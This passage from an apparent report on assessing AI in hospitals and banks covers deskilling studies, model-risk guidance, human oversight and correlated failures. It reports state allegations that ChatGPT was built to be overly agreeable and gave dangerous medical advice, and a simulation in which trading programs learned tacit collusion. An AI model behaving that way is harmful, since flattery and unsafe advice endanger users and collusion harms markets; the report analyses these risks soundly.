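At Penda, by contrast, clinicians often didn't fully follow good advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. A hospital therefore can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether staff trust a tool too much or too little, since they should accept nearly all the advice of a very good one. It has to count how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. A training exercise with some deliberately wrong drafts would let it count wrong acceptances without putting patients at risk.

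### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from a 2025 study in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

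The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", partly because every participant had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, was more cautious in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). Total colonoscopies, evidently including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if AI had not affected their skills. The study also had no comparison group of centres without AI. The drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, and some of it could be those rates returning to normal after unusually good months.

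A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
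|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds were an estimated 31% lower. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a loss that large, but is compatible with a smaller one.

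The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. All the doctors went through the three phases in the same order, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies also measured different things, since not every polyp is an adenoma. Skill loss remains plausible but unproven. A department can look for it with little extra work by recording results from some sessions without AI, which it would need anyway to know how well its doctors would cope if the software stopped working.

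### The harm of withholding a useful tool

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a sound that led to a diagnosis of a congenital heart defect. Njeri told Michigan Public that she would otherwise have sent him home. If Penda had withheld the tool, nobody would have filed an incident report about the missed diagnosis, because nobody would have known that a tool could have prevented it.

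One case can't show how often this happens, but a large Swedish breast-screening trial gives an estimate for a different kind of tool. Sánchez reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two people read each one. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and did not increase the share of healthy women wrongly flagged.

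At those rates, among 1,000 women with cancer, screening with AI would miss 195 and standard screening would miss 262. A hospital that logged only AI errors would record 195 missed cancers if it adopted the tool and none if it didn't, even though it would miss 67 more cancers without the tool. The assessor therefore has to count errors in existing care as well.

For the same reason, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers if it waited another year for more evidence. Some of those cancers might never have caused illness, and the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, so the number of lives at stake is unknown. Waiting is easier to justify for a tool like Penda's, whose benefit to patients is still uncertain.

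### Consumer chatbots

Hospitals can monitor the AI tools they introduce, but nobody can monitor chatbots in the same way when people at home ask them about chest pain or suicidal thoughts. On 14 October 2026, eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accused ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to commit suicide or hurt others. According to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. The states still have to prove these allegations.

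OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour. It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures don't reveal much about the users the lawsuits describe, because a small number of teenagers could spend hours a day in harmful conversations without changing the average much. The reported reply also focuses on children and doesn't directly address the allegation about medical advice.

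The states are seeking civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless the developer can show that the models are aligned with human values. This demand brings a concern from the catastrophic framing into a consumer protection case.

Lawsuits can expose serious individual cases and force a company to disclose documents, but they don't give a rate of harm. Calculating one would require knowing how many people asked for medical advice, what the chatbot told them and what happened afterwards. OpenAI has the conversations but usually doesn't know the outcomes, and the emergency staff who see those outcomes may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Doctors could start by asking patients whether they consulted a chatbot and what it advised. They should record good advice as well as bad, including cases where a chatbot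 persuaded somebody to seek care in time.

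## Assessing an AI model or agent inside one bank

Banks used statistical models to grant loans, set prices and spot fraud for decades before generative AI existed, so their supervisors had to work out early how to check these models. A lender also eventually learns whether each borrower it accepted repaid, whereas a hospital may never learn what a missed diagnosis led to. The established methods therefore work well for a model that makes predictions and leaves the decision to someone else, but less well for an AI agent that moves money. US bank regulators have dealt with such models and agents separately since April 2026.

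### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

For fifteen years the main US guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 alongside an identical bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). According to the letter, a model can cause losses because it is wrong or because people use a sound model for a purpose its developers never intended. Supervisors expected each bank to keep an inventory of its models, have people independent of the developers test them, and review every model at least once a year.

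On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced the letter with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance keeps most of the letter's ideas but drops many of its fixed requirements. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor, lists annual policy reviews, a checklist of tasks for internal auditors and detailed tests for market-risk models among those dropped.

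SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. **Model risk** is the potential for adverse financial consequences from a model, including from decisions based on its output.

The guidance breaks model risk into parts, which two hypothetical models can illustrate. One scores applicants for personal loans, and the bank has lent $4 billion based on its scores. The other predicts which customers will open a marketing email.

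- **Inherent risk** comes from how the model works: its complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. The email model could easily be the more complex of the two.
- **Exposure** is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can measure it, for instance by the size of the portfolio, so the loan model's exposure is $4 billion.
- **Purpose** is a judgement about what the model is for. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank above models that don't.
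- **Materiality** is exposure and purpose taken together. The overall model risk is the inherent risk seen in the light of that materiality.

The loan model is plainly material. Because the email model isn't, the bank may only have to list it, monitor its performance and watch for a change that would make it material. That could happen quickly if the marketing team started using the email score to decide who sees an offer of a cheaper loan, because the score would then help set the terms on which people borrow.

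The agencies also expect a bank to consider its models together, because several of them may rely on the same data or assumption. A wrong forecast of house prices could make the lending model, the capital model and the model of future losses fail at the same time.

**Effective challenge** means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank for others to act on what they find. An expert validator whose bonus depends on lending volume isn't independent, and one whose reports nobody has to answer lacks standing. An assessor can check for effective challenge by asking for the last three models that validators delayed, restricted or rejected. If there are none, either the bank's models have all been very good or its validators can't stop a bad one.

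### Validating a credit model

**Validation** determines whether a model performs as expected for its use, and where it fails. Banks normally validate a model before first use. A bank with an urgent need may use the model before validating it, but should then limit its use or monitor it more closely. SR 26-2 divides validation into three components.

The first is **conceptual soundness**, which concerns the design. For the loan model, a validator would ask why the developers chose each input, whether the data include a recession, and whether a sensible alternative model produces similar results. Asking why antibiotic orders were an input would have exposed a flaw in the Epic sepsis tool.

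**Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gave 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, and 260 defaulted instead of the expected 200. At a loss of $6,000 per default, the 60 extra defaults cost the bank $360,000. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 28, so it probably wouldn't explain the extra 60. But defaults aren't independent in a recession, when many people lose their jobs at once. The validator therefore has to find out whether the model ranked borrowers badly or the economy got worse for all of them.

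Ordinary outcomes analysis misses the applicants the bank refused. They never get the chance to repay, so no record shows which refusals were mistakes. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off. Suppose the bank lends to 500 of them, the model predicts that 60 will default, and only 40 do. That gap is too large to put down to chance, so the model has been overstating the risk of applicants in this group. The bank loses money on the loans that default, which is presumably why a lender under pressure to cut losses would skip the experiment.

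The last component is **ongoing monitoring**, which checks whether the model still works well as products, customers and markets change. A bank that starts taking applications through a phone app may attract younger borrowers than those in the data used to develop the model. If performance declines, the bank can adjust the output by hand, recalibrate the model or build a new one.

Assessing a model is harder when the bank buys it, because the supplier may withhold the code and training data. The agencies hold that the same principles apply. In practice, a bank that can't inspect the design has to rely more on outcomes, which a new product doesn't have yet.

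### What the revision leaves out

SR 26-2 is not binding, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law, or whose poor management of model risk amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. Because the guidance contains no requirements, a supplier's assurance that its product "complies with SR 26-2" is worth very little.

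It is also meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may find it relevant. The great majority of US banks are smaller than that. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, the agencies' umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use for AI. That guide is probably a better indication of what an examiner will ask a small state-chartered bank.

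The guidance's largest omission is generative and agentic AI, which a footnote excludes as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls for these systems under its general risk management. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that British financial firms reported to their regulators in 2026. This report has no comparable US figure, but if American banks are similar, the guidance excludes more than half of their AI systems.

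The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the revision. The OCC (2026) added that it wanted to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. There is a good case for that, because an annual review of a simple model that hasn't changed in three years takes time from people who could be testing the loan model.

The reason for excluding generative AI, that it changes quickly, is weaker. Questions about purpose, independent testing and monitoring don't depend on the details of the technology, even if rapid change makes detailed rules hard to write. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that SR 26-2 doesn't settle who governs systems that act without being asked, and challenges banks to name the person accountable for each AI agent in a critical process.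 Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026). He accepts that the federal guidance stopped short of rules but thinks examiners already have tools they can use.

In April the three agencies also said they would soon publish a request for information on model risk, focusing on generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and imposes no duties, so it can't fill the gap by itself.

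### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, a guide for its examiners that is aimed mostly at the generative and agentic systems SR 26-2 leaves out. Following an executive order that took effect that autumn, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers even a chatbot that explains overdraft fees, and a reader who takes it to mean superintelligence in the catastrophic-risk sense will badly misread a bank's risk register.

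Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the framework sets no expectations for banks and doesn't require them to assess themselves with it. Many will do so anyway, because it shows them what an examiner may consider. Its sixteen components fall under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

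The central idea of the OCC's framework is that a bank can classify a use of AI by the consequences of failure, the **transfer of agency** (how much power to act the bank has handed over) and the degree of human oversight. These matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive the data are, what the system has permission to do and what else depends on it.

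The OCC offers illustrative risk tiers, which banks don't have to adopt. The table applies the OCC's factors to three systems. The ratings in the last row are a worked example, not the OCC's own.

| | Rules-based payment agent | Drafting assistant | Credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it fails | Money goes to the wrong accounts | An internal memo contains a mistake | The bank makes bad loans and refuses good borrowers |
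| Can the bank reverse it? | Often not, once the recipient has moved the money | Yes, until somebody relies on the memo | Partly, but a refused applicant may have paid more elsewhere |
| Transfer of agency | Complete, within its rules | None | Large if the bank follows the score automatically |
| Human oversight | Usually after the payment | Before anyone uses the draft | Usually only for borderline cases |
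| Rating | High | Low | High |

The credit model and the payment agent get the same rating for different reasons. The payment agent can do damage within seconds through a single payment, while the credit model usually does damage slowly, over thousands of decisions that each look reasonable. The payment agent might drop to a middle tier if it could only move money between a customer's own accounts, and the drafting assistant would rise if staff began sending its text to customers without reading it.

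The three systems also come under different documents. SR 26-2 applies to the credit model, which is a conventional statistical model, but not to the drafting assistant, which is generative. The payment agent follows fixed rules, so it would normally fall outside the definition of a model, and of the two documents, only the OCC's framework addresses it. A lender that adds a language model to read payslips before the credit model scores applicants will need to consult both.

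### Knight Capital and the danger of simple automation

The best evidence for the OCC's view of sophistication is a software failure at Knight Capital that involved no AI. Knight was one of the largest traders of US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software began making unintended trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. A rival took it over the following year.

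The US Securities and Exchange Commission later explained the cause. Knight's staff had installed new code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old, unused function, and a signal intended for the new code switched it on. The old function should have stopped sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that tracked how much had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the software made more than 4 million trades.

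Knight was a broker, not a bank, so the bank agencies' guidance would not have applied to it. Software of this kind would probably also have fallen outside SR 26-2's definition of a model. Validators could have checked every statistical model the firm owned without finding the fault, because the fault was in how staff installed an update and in the lack of a limit that would have halted trading.

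A bank should ask how much money a payment agent could lose before somebody stops it. An agent that can make 40 payments a minute of up to $5,000 each could send $200,000 a minute to the wrong accounts. If a person took half an hour to notice, the bank would lose $6 million. A separate program that halts all payments after $250,000 in unusual payments would stop the agent in 75 seconds. This limit works even when nobody knows why the agent failed, so it is useful for AI systems whose reasoning nobody can fully follow. However, on a busy day it will also hold up payments that customers need.

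### Whether AI should be its own category of risk

OCC examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. A bad loan is a credit loss whether a person or a program approved it, so the people who understand credit should deal with it. A separate AI committee could easily end up responsible for many kinds of risk that its members lack the expertise to manage.

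The drawback appears when one bank uses the same foundation model in a dozen places. The fraud team may see a small operational risk, the lending team a small credit risk and the complaints team a small compliance risk, but a faulty update would affect all of them at once. Under SR 26-2, sound practice includes adding up the risk from models that depend on one another. The OCC explicitly said that its framework implies no such requirement for Super Intelligence, although it suggests tracing how a failure might spread between categories. These priorities are backwards, because shared foundation models create more common dependence than most older models did. A bank can correct for this by keeping one inventory of the foundation model and version each use relies on.

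### A fair-lending check

The agencies define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and their examples are the bank's own losses and bad decisions. A model can pass every test above and still be unfair to applicants, a problem that fair-lending tests check for.

The simplest fairness measure compares approval rates. Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants in group A and 42% in group B. The **adverse impact ratio** is 0.42 ÷ 0.60, or 0.70. Analysts often compare it with 0.80, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring. To reach 0.80 here, the bank would have to approve 48% of group B. No lending statute makes 0.80 a pass mark, so a lower ratio is a reason to investigate, and a higher one doesn't guarantee that the bank is complying with the law.

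Whether chance could explain a gap in approval rates depends on the number of applicants. With 1,000 in each group, chance alone would almost never produce a gap of 18 percentage points. With 50 in each group, the same rates mean 30 approvals against 21, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The result also depends on whether the comparison uses approvals or refusals. If a bank approved 96% of one group and 92% of the other, the ratio of approval rates would be 0.96, which looks acceptable, but the second group would be refused twice as often.

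Nor does the ratio reveal why the rates differ. In this example the bank treats both groups identically once it knows how much debt an applicant has, approving 70% of those with little debt and 20% of those with a lot:

| | Group A applicants | Group A approved | Group B applicants | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little debt | 800 | 560 | 440 | 308 |
| A lot of debt | 200 | 40 | 560 | 112 |
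| Total | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 420 (42%) |

The whole gap comes from the difference in debt. The bank still needs to check whether debt predicts default equally well in both groups. If the model predicts a 3% default rate for similar borrowers from each group, but those in group B default at only 2%, it is overstating the risk of lending to them. The bank also needs to check whether a different model would do the job with a smaller gap. Suppose an alternative approves 58% of group A and 48% of group B, for a ratio of 0.83, and raises expected losses from $3.0 million to $3.1 million. To keep its current model, the bank has to be able to defend rejecting the fairer one over an extra $100,000 in expected losses.

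The test is awkward to carry out because US rules generally forbid lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending. Analysts usually estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, which adds error.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. **Disparate treatment**, which remains illegal, means treating an applicant worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. **Disparate impact** means that a neutral-looking policy harms a protected group more than others. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a lender must show a business need for such a policy, and can still lose the case if a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need.

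An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact liability the lowest enforcement priority, and the OCC removed it from its examinations that July. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a bank's liability under the Act may depend on which version of the regulation was in force when it made its decision.

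The disparate-impact doctrine still applies under other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and regulators can't overrule that decision. States can also act under their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that its automated underwriting had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that the company had failed to test for this. An assessor who drops the test because federal examiners no longer ask for it therefore exposes the bank to legal risk. The bank also has a commercial reason to run the test, because it loses customers when its model overstates their risk, as it does for group B in the example.

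### The British approach: existing rules and named managers

British regulators have chosen not to write separate AI rules for finance. Banks already have to manage their models, treat customers fairly and keep services running, and those duties apply whatever technology they use. Under the Equality Act 2010, a policy that disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless the lender can justify it as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. A British bank therefore still has a clear legal reason to run the approval-rate test.

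The most distinctive part is the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named people responsible for areas of a bank's business. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, the regulators can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This partly answers American Banker's challenge. A British bank should at least be able to name the executive responsible for the business that uses an agent, though perhaps not anyone who understands how the agent works. "Reasonable steps" is also vague when the technology is new. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for waiting to see what happened and asked the FCA to spell out what it expects of senior managers.

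The regulators do collect better information than most. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), produced with the FCA, is their fourth survey of the subject. As DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports, 196 firms responded, and 105 of them answered the full set of questions, including those on agents. Among the 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one kind:

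| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

On the OCC's reasoning, the 46% deserve more attention than the 2% (about two firms) that headlines concentrated on, because an agent that follows fixed rules can still do a great deal of harm if the rules let it handle money. For now, most of these agents seem to be used for less dangerous tasks. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within a year, for any of the most sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself either, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*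 (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times.

The figures on checking are less comforting. While 94% of the firms had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews or tests for data leakage. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Yet only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the outside systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, as 凤凰网财经 reports. In the terms of SR 26-2, many of these firms have a policy on validation and are taking somebody else's word for the result. (That many of them depend on the same few suppliers is a separate danger, and no single bank can assess it alone.)

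The survey data are self-reported, and the regulators don't present them as a full picture of the sector. Firms that monitor their AI carefully may also have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. If so, the true share of firms that monitor their AI is below half.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which is both central bank and financial regulator, opened a consultation in November 2025 on proposed guidelines specifically for AI. The guidelines would apply to every kind of financial institution, in proportion to its size and use of AI, and would explicitly cover generative AI and agents.

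Under the proposal, the board and senior management would be responsible for overseeing AI risk. Each institution would identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory, and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Higher-rated uses would need stronger controls covering data, fairness, explainability, human oversight, suppliers, testing and monitoring. The regulator proposed giving institutions a year to prepare.

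This method ranks the earlier examples much as the OCC's does. The payment agent is simple but scores high on impact and reliance, while the drafting assistant is complex but scores low on both. The main difference is that complexity counts in Singapore's rating, as it does in inherent risk under SR 26-2. That seems sensible, because complexity makes a failure harder to foresee and to explain afterwards, even if it may not make the failure worse.

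An institution that ignores guidelines in Singapore won't be fined for it, but it can expect the regulator to think worse of how it manages risk, so the guidelines have more force than SR 26-2. Of the three countries, Singapore would give an assessor the most complete checklist, Britain the clearest answer about who is responsible, and the United States the most detailed account of how to validate a conventional model, and a bank can use all three.

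### Doubts about the human in the loop

Most of these approaches ultimately rely on a person. In May 2026 the OCC supported banks' "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI, with human oversight built into the work (Goodwin, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). Its November framework distinguishes a **human in the loop**, who reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a **human on the loop**, who monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene.

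"Practical ability" is the difficult part. Knight had people on the loop. Its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that pointed to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When engineers intervened, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well.

European authorities have long been sceptical of token human reviewers. EU data-protection regulators count human involvement in an automated decision only if it is meaningful and the person has the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, even though a bank employee formally decides. The EU's AI Act also explicitly requires that overseers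 of high-risk systems, including credit scoring, be able to guard against automation bias, which the radiologists showed when they followed wrong suggestions on mammograms.

Volume makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 refunds a day, 1% of them wrong, and two employees split the review, working seven hours each. They have about 25 seconds per refund. If they catch half of the errors at that speed, they approve ten wrong refunds a day.

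The bank might lose less money by reviewing fewer refunds. Say 400 of the refunds are large, averaging $2,000, and the rest are under $100. If the employees check only the large ones, they have about two minutes for each and might catch 90% of the errors. All 16 wrong small refunds would then go through, raising the number of missed errors from 10 to about 16. But the expected daily loss would fall from as much as $4,800 to at most $2,400, because the employees would catch nearly all the errors in large refunds. This result depends on invented catch rates. A bank can measure its own by adding known errors to the queue, as a hospital can with wrong drafts.

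The calculation also counts only money the bank pays out by mistake. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer bears the loss, and a reviewer who sees only approvals won't find the error. The bank also has to have reviewers check a sample of refusals.

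## Assessing failures that many banks or hospitals would share

A bank can check every model it uses and still be exposed to a failure that hits its competitors on the same day. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance a year of a serious model failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten banks have one in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten rely on one supplier's model, and the failures come from that model, the chance is 1 in 100. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year in both cases, and an assessor who examines any one bank finds the same 1% risk.

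| Arrangement | At least one bank fails | At least five fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 9.6% | About 1 in 40 million | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Two suppliers with five banks each | 2% | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| One supplier | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Failures occur about once a decade on average when banks use independent models, but only about once a century when they all rely on a single supplier. The single-supplier arrangement is more dangerous because one failure affects every bank at once, yet it will usually have fewer failures on record.

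Customers of a failed bank can switch to another unless all ten fail together. Suppose the cost rises with the square of the number of banks that fail together, so that one failure costs £100 million and ten cost £10 billion. The expected cost is then about £11 million a year if the banks use independent models and £100 million if they share one supplier.

If nine-tenths of each bank's 1% chance of failure comes from its own mistakes and only a tenth from a common supplier, the chance that all ten banks fail together is still about 1 in 1,000. An assessor therefore has to look for common causes directly, because each bank's results may improve while those causes remain.

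### Similar models and the 2010 flash crash

Traders that use different suppliers can still fail together if their programs respond to the same events in the same way. On 6 May 2010, a US fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. US regulators later found that the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

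High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts, then rapidly traded them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program counted these trades as volume and sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. Other firms' systems paused because of the strange price movements, which left even fewer buyers. Shares in some well-known companies briefly traded for a cent.

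The futures stopped falling after the exchange's automatic safeguard halted trading in them for five seconds. Prices recovered much of their loss within about twenty minutes. People still argue about the cause, partly because US authorities charged a London trader in 2015 with adding to the selling pressure by placing orders he meant to cancel. But in every account, much of the damage came from interactions between the programs, which testing each one separately would probably have missed.

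On 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised a related concern about traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, had warned in June that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, according to Constantin's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026).

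This was mostly a warning about the future. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* found that trading firms were using more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work. The Bank expects that to change if AI starts to outperform older models in firms' own tests.

### What experiments find about AI traders

The most reassuring evidence comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee. They gave language models the instructions from an earlier laboratory experiment in which financial professionals traded an imaginary asset. Traders took turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each saw the price and the earlier trades, and received a private hint about the asset's value.

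Copying other traders, or **herding**, is a mistake in the basic game. In a simplified version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and each trader gets a hint that is right 70% of the time. The first trader's hint points to 100, so he buys and the price rises to 70. The second trader's hint points to 0, which cancels out the first hint. The asset is therefore worth 50 on average, and the second trader should sell at 70 instead of buying.

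The language models followed their private hints more often than the professionals had, and herded less. Hansen and Lee concluded that wider use of AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. But the models did herd when told to maximise profit in a version of the game where following the crowd makes money. In other variations the models showed some human-like biases.

The result holds, but it covers only one way for traders to end up on the same side. In the experiment, each trader's hint was private. If ten traders have independent hints that are right 70% of the time, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 170,000. If all ten use the same model to read the same news, and the model is also right 70% of the time, that chance is 30%. A test for herding would not detect this, because none of the traders copied another.

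Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) addresses this problem more directly. It describes a simulated stock market in which language models played value investors, trend followers and other roles. The market produced both sensible prices and bubbles. The agents followed their instructions, so similar instructions could make them trade alike. But Lopez-Lira chose the mix of roles, so the simulation can't show how varied the instructions would be in a real market.

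AI traders can also do harm by learning not to compete. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several programs learned to trade by trial and error. Although the programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, they learned to trade less on their information than competitors normally would. This kept their profits high and made prices less informative.

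Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. In calmer markets, each program learned to trade cautiously and to retaliate when the price suggested that another had become aggressive. In noisier markets, the programs learned poorly. A program that lost money on an aggressive strategy through bad luck never tried it again, so they all settled on caution. Regulators would find no sign of a conspiracy in the records of this second group.

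These programs used a simple learning method over very many rounds in a stable artificial market. Real markets change while a program is learning, and current agents work differently. The study establishes that collusion without agreement is possible, but it provides much less evidence about how common it would be.

The Bank of England is running its own simulations. In Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements, language-model agents manage portfolios in an artificial market while central banks observe them. Breeden told Parliament in April that such work could also explore how to write agents' objectives to take account of public policy. An obvious first experiment would vary how many agents share a model while keeping their instructions fixed.

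### Agents that move deposits

Bank runs had already become much faster before customers had AI agents. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. Requests for roughly $100 billion more were pending the next morning, and regulators closed the bank that day.

An agent that watches interest rates and news could shorten this further. Suppose a bank has £50 billion in deposits and £12 billion in cash that it can pay out at once. If worried customers withdraw £1 billion a day, the bank has twelve days to borrow, sell assets or reassure people. If agents control 30% of the deposits and all respond to the same report within an hour, they try to move £15 billion. If those withdrawals are spread evenly over the hour, the cash runs out in 48 minutes.

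Every one of those agents may have done what its owner wanted. The Financial Policy Committee, which is legally responsible for identifying risks to the UK financial system as a whole, made this point in the Bank of England's November *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). It warned that common responses to information or incentives could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and authorities less time to react. A year earlier, Suchitra Nair of the consultancy Deloitte had described the same route to a bank run in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

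The bank in the example could limit agents to moving a fifth of the money they control each day. Agents could then withdraw £3 billion a day, which would give the bank four days. But customers who knew about the limit would have a reason to tell their agents to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, so the limit might make runs slower but more frequent.

Some banks have gone further and restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. The Committee took no position on this, but it wanted urgent answers about who is liable when an agent makes a mistake, and a way to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. Tracing agents this way would help in a bank run as well as in a dispute, because a bank can slow agents' withdrawals only if it can tell them apart from people's.

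The Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. That fits the Bank's survey, which found few firms using agents for the most sensitive tasks. The judgement could soon be out of date, since the Committee had said in the spring that the risks might rise rapidly.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

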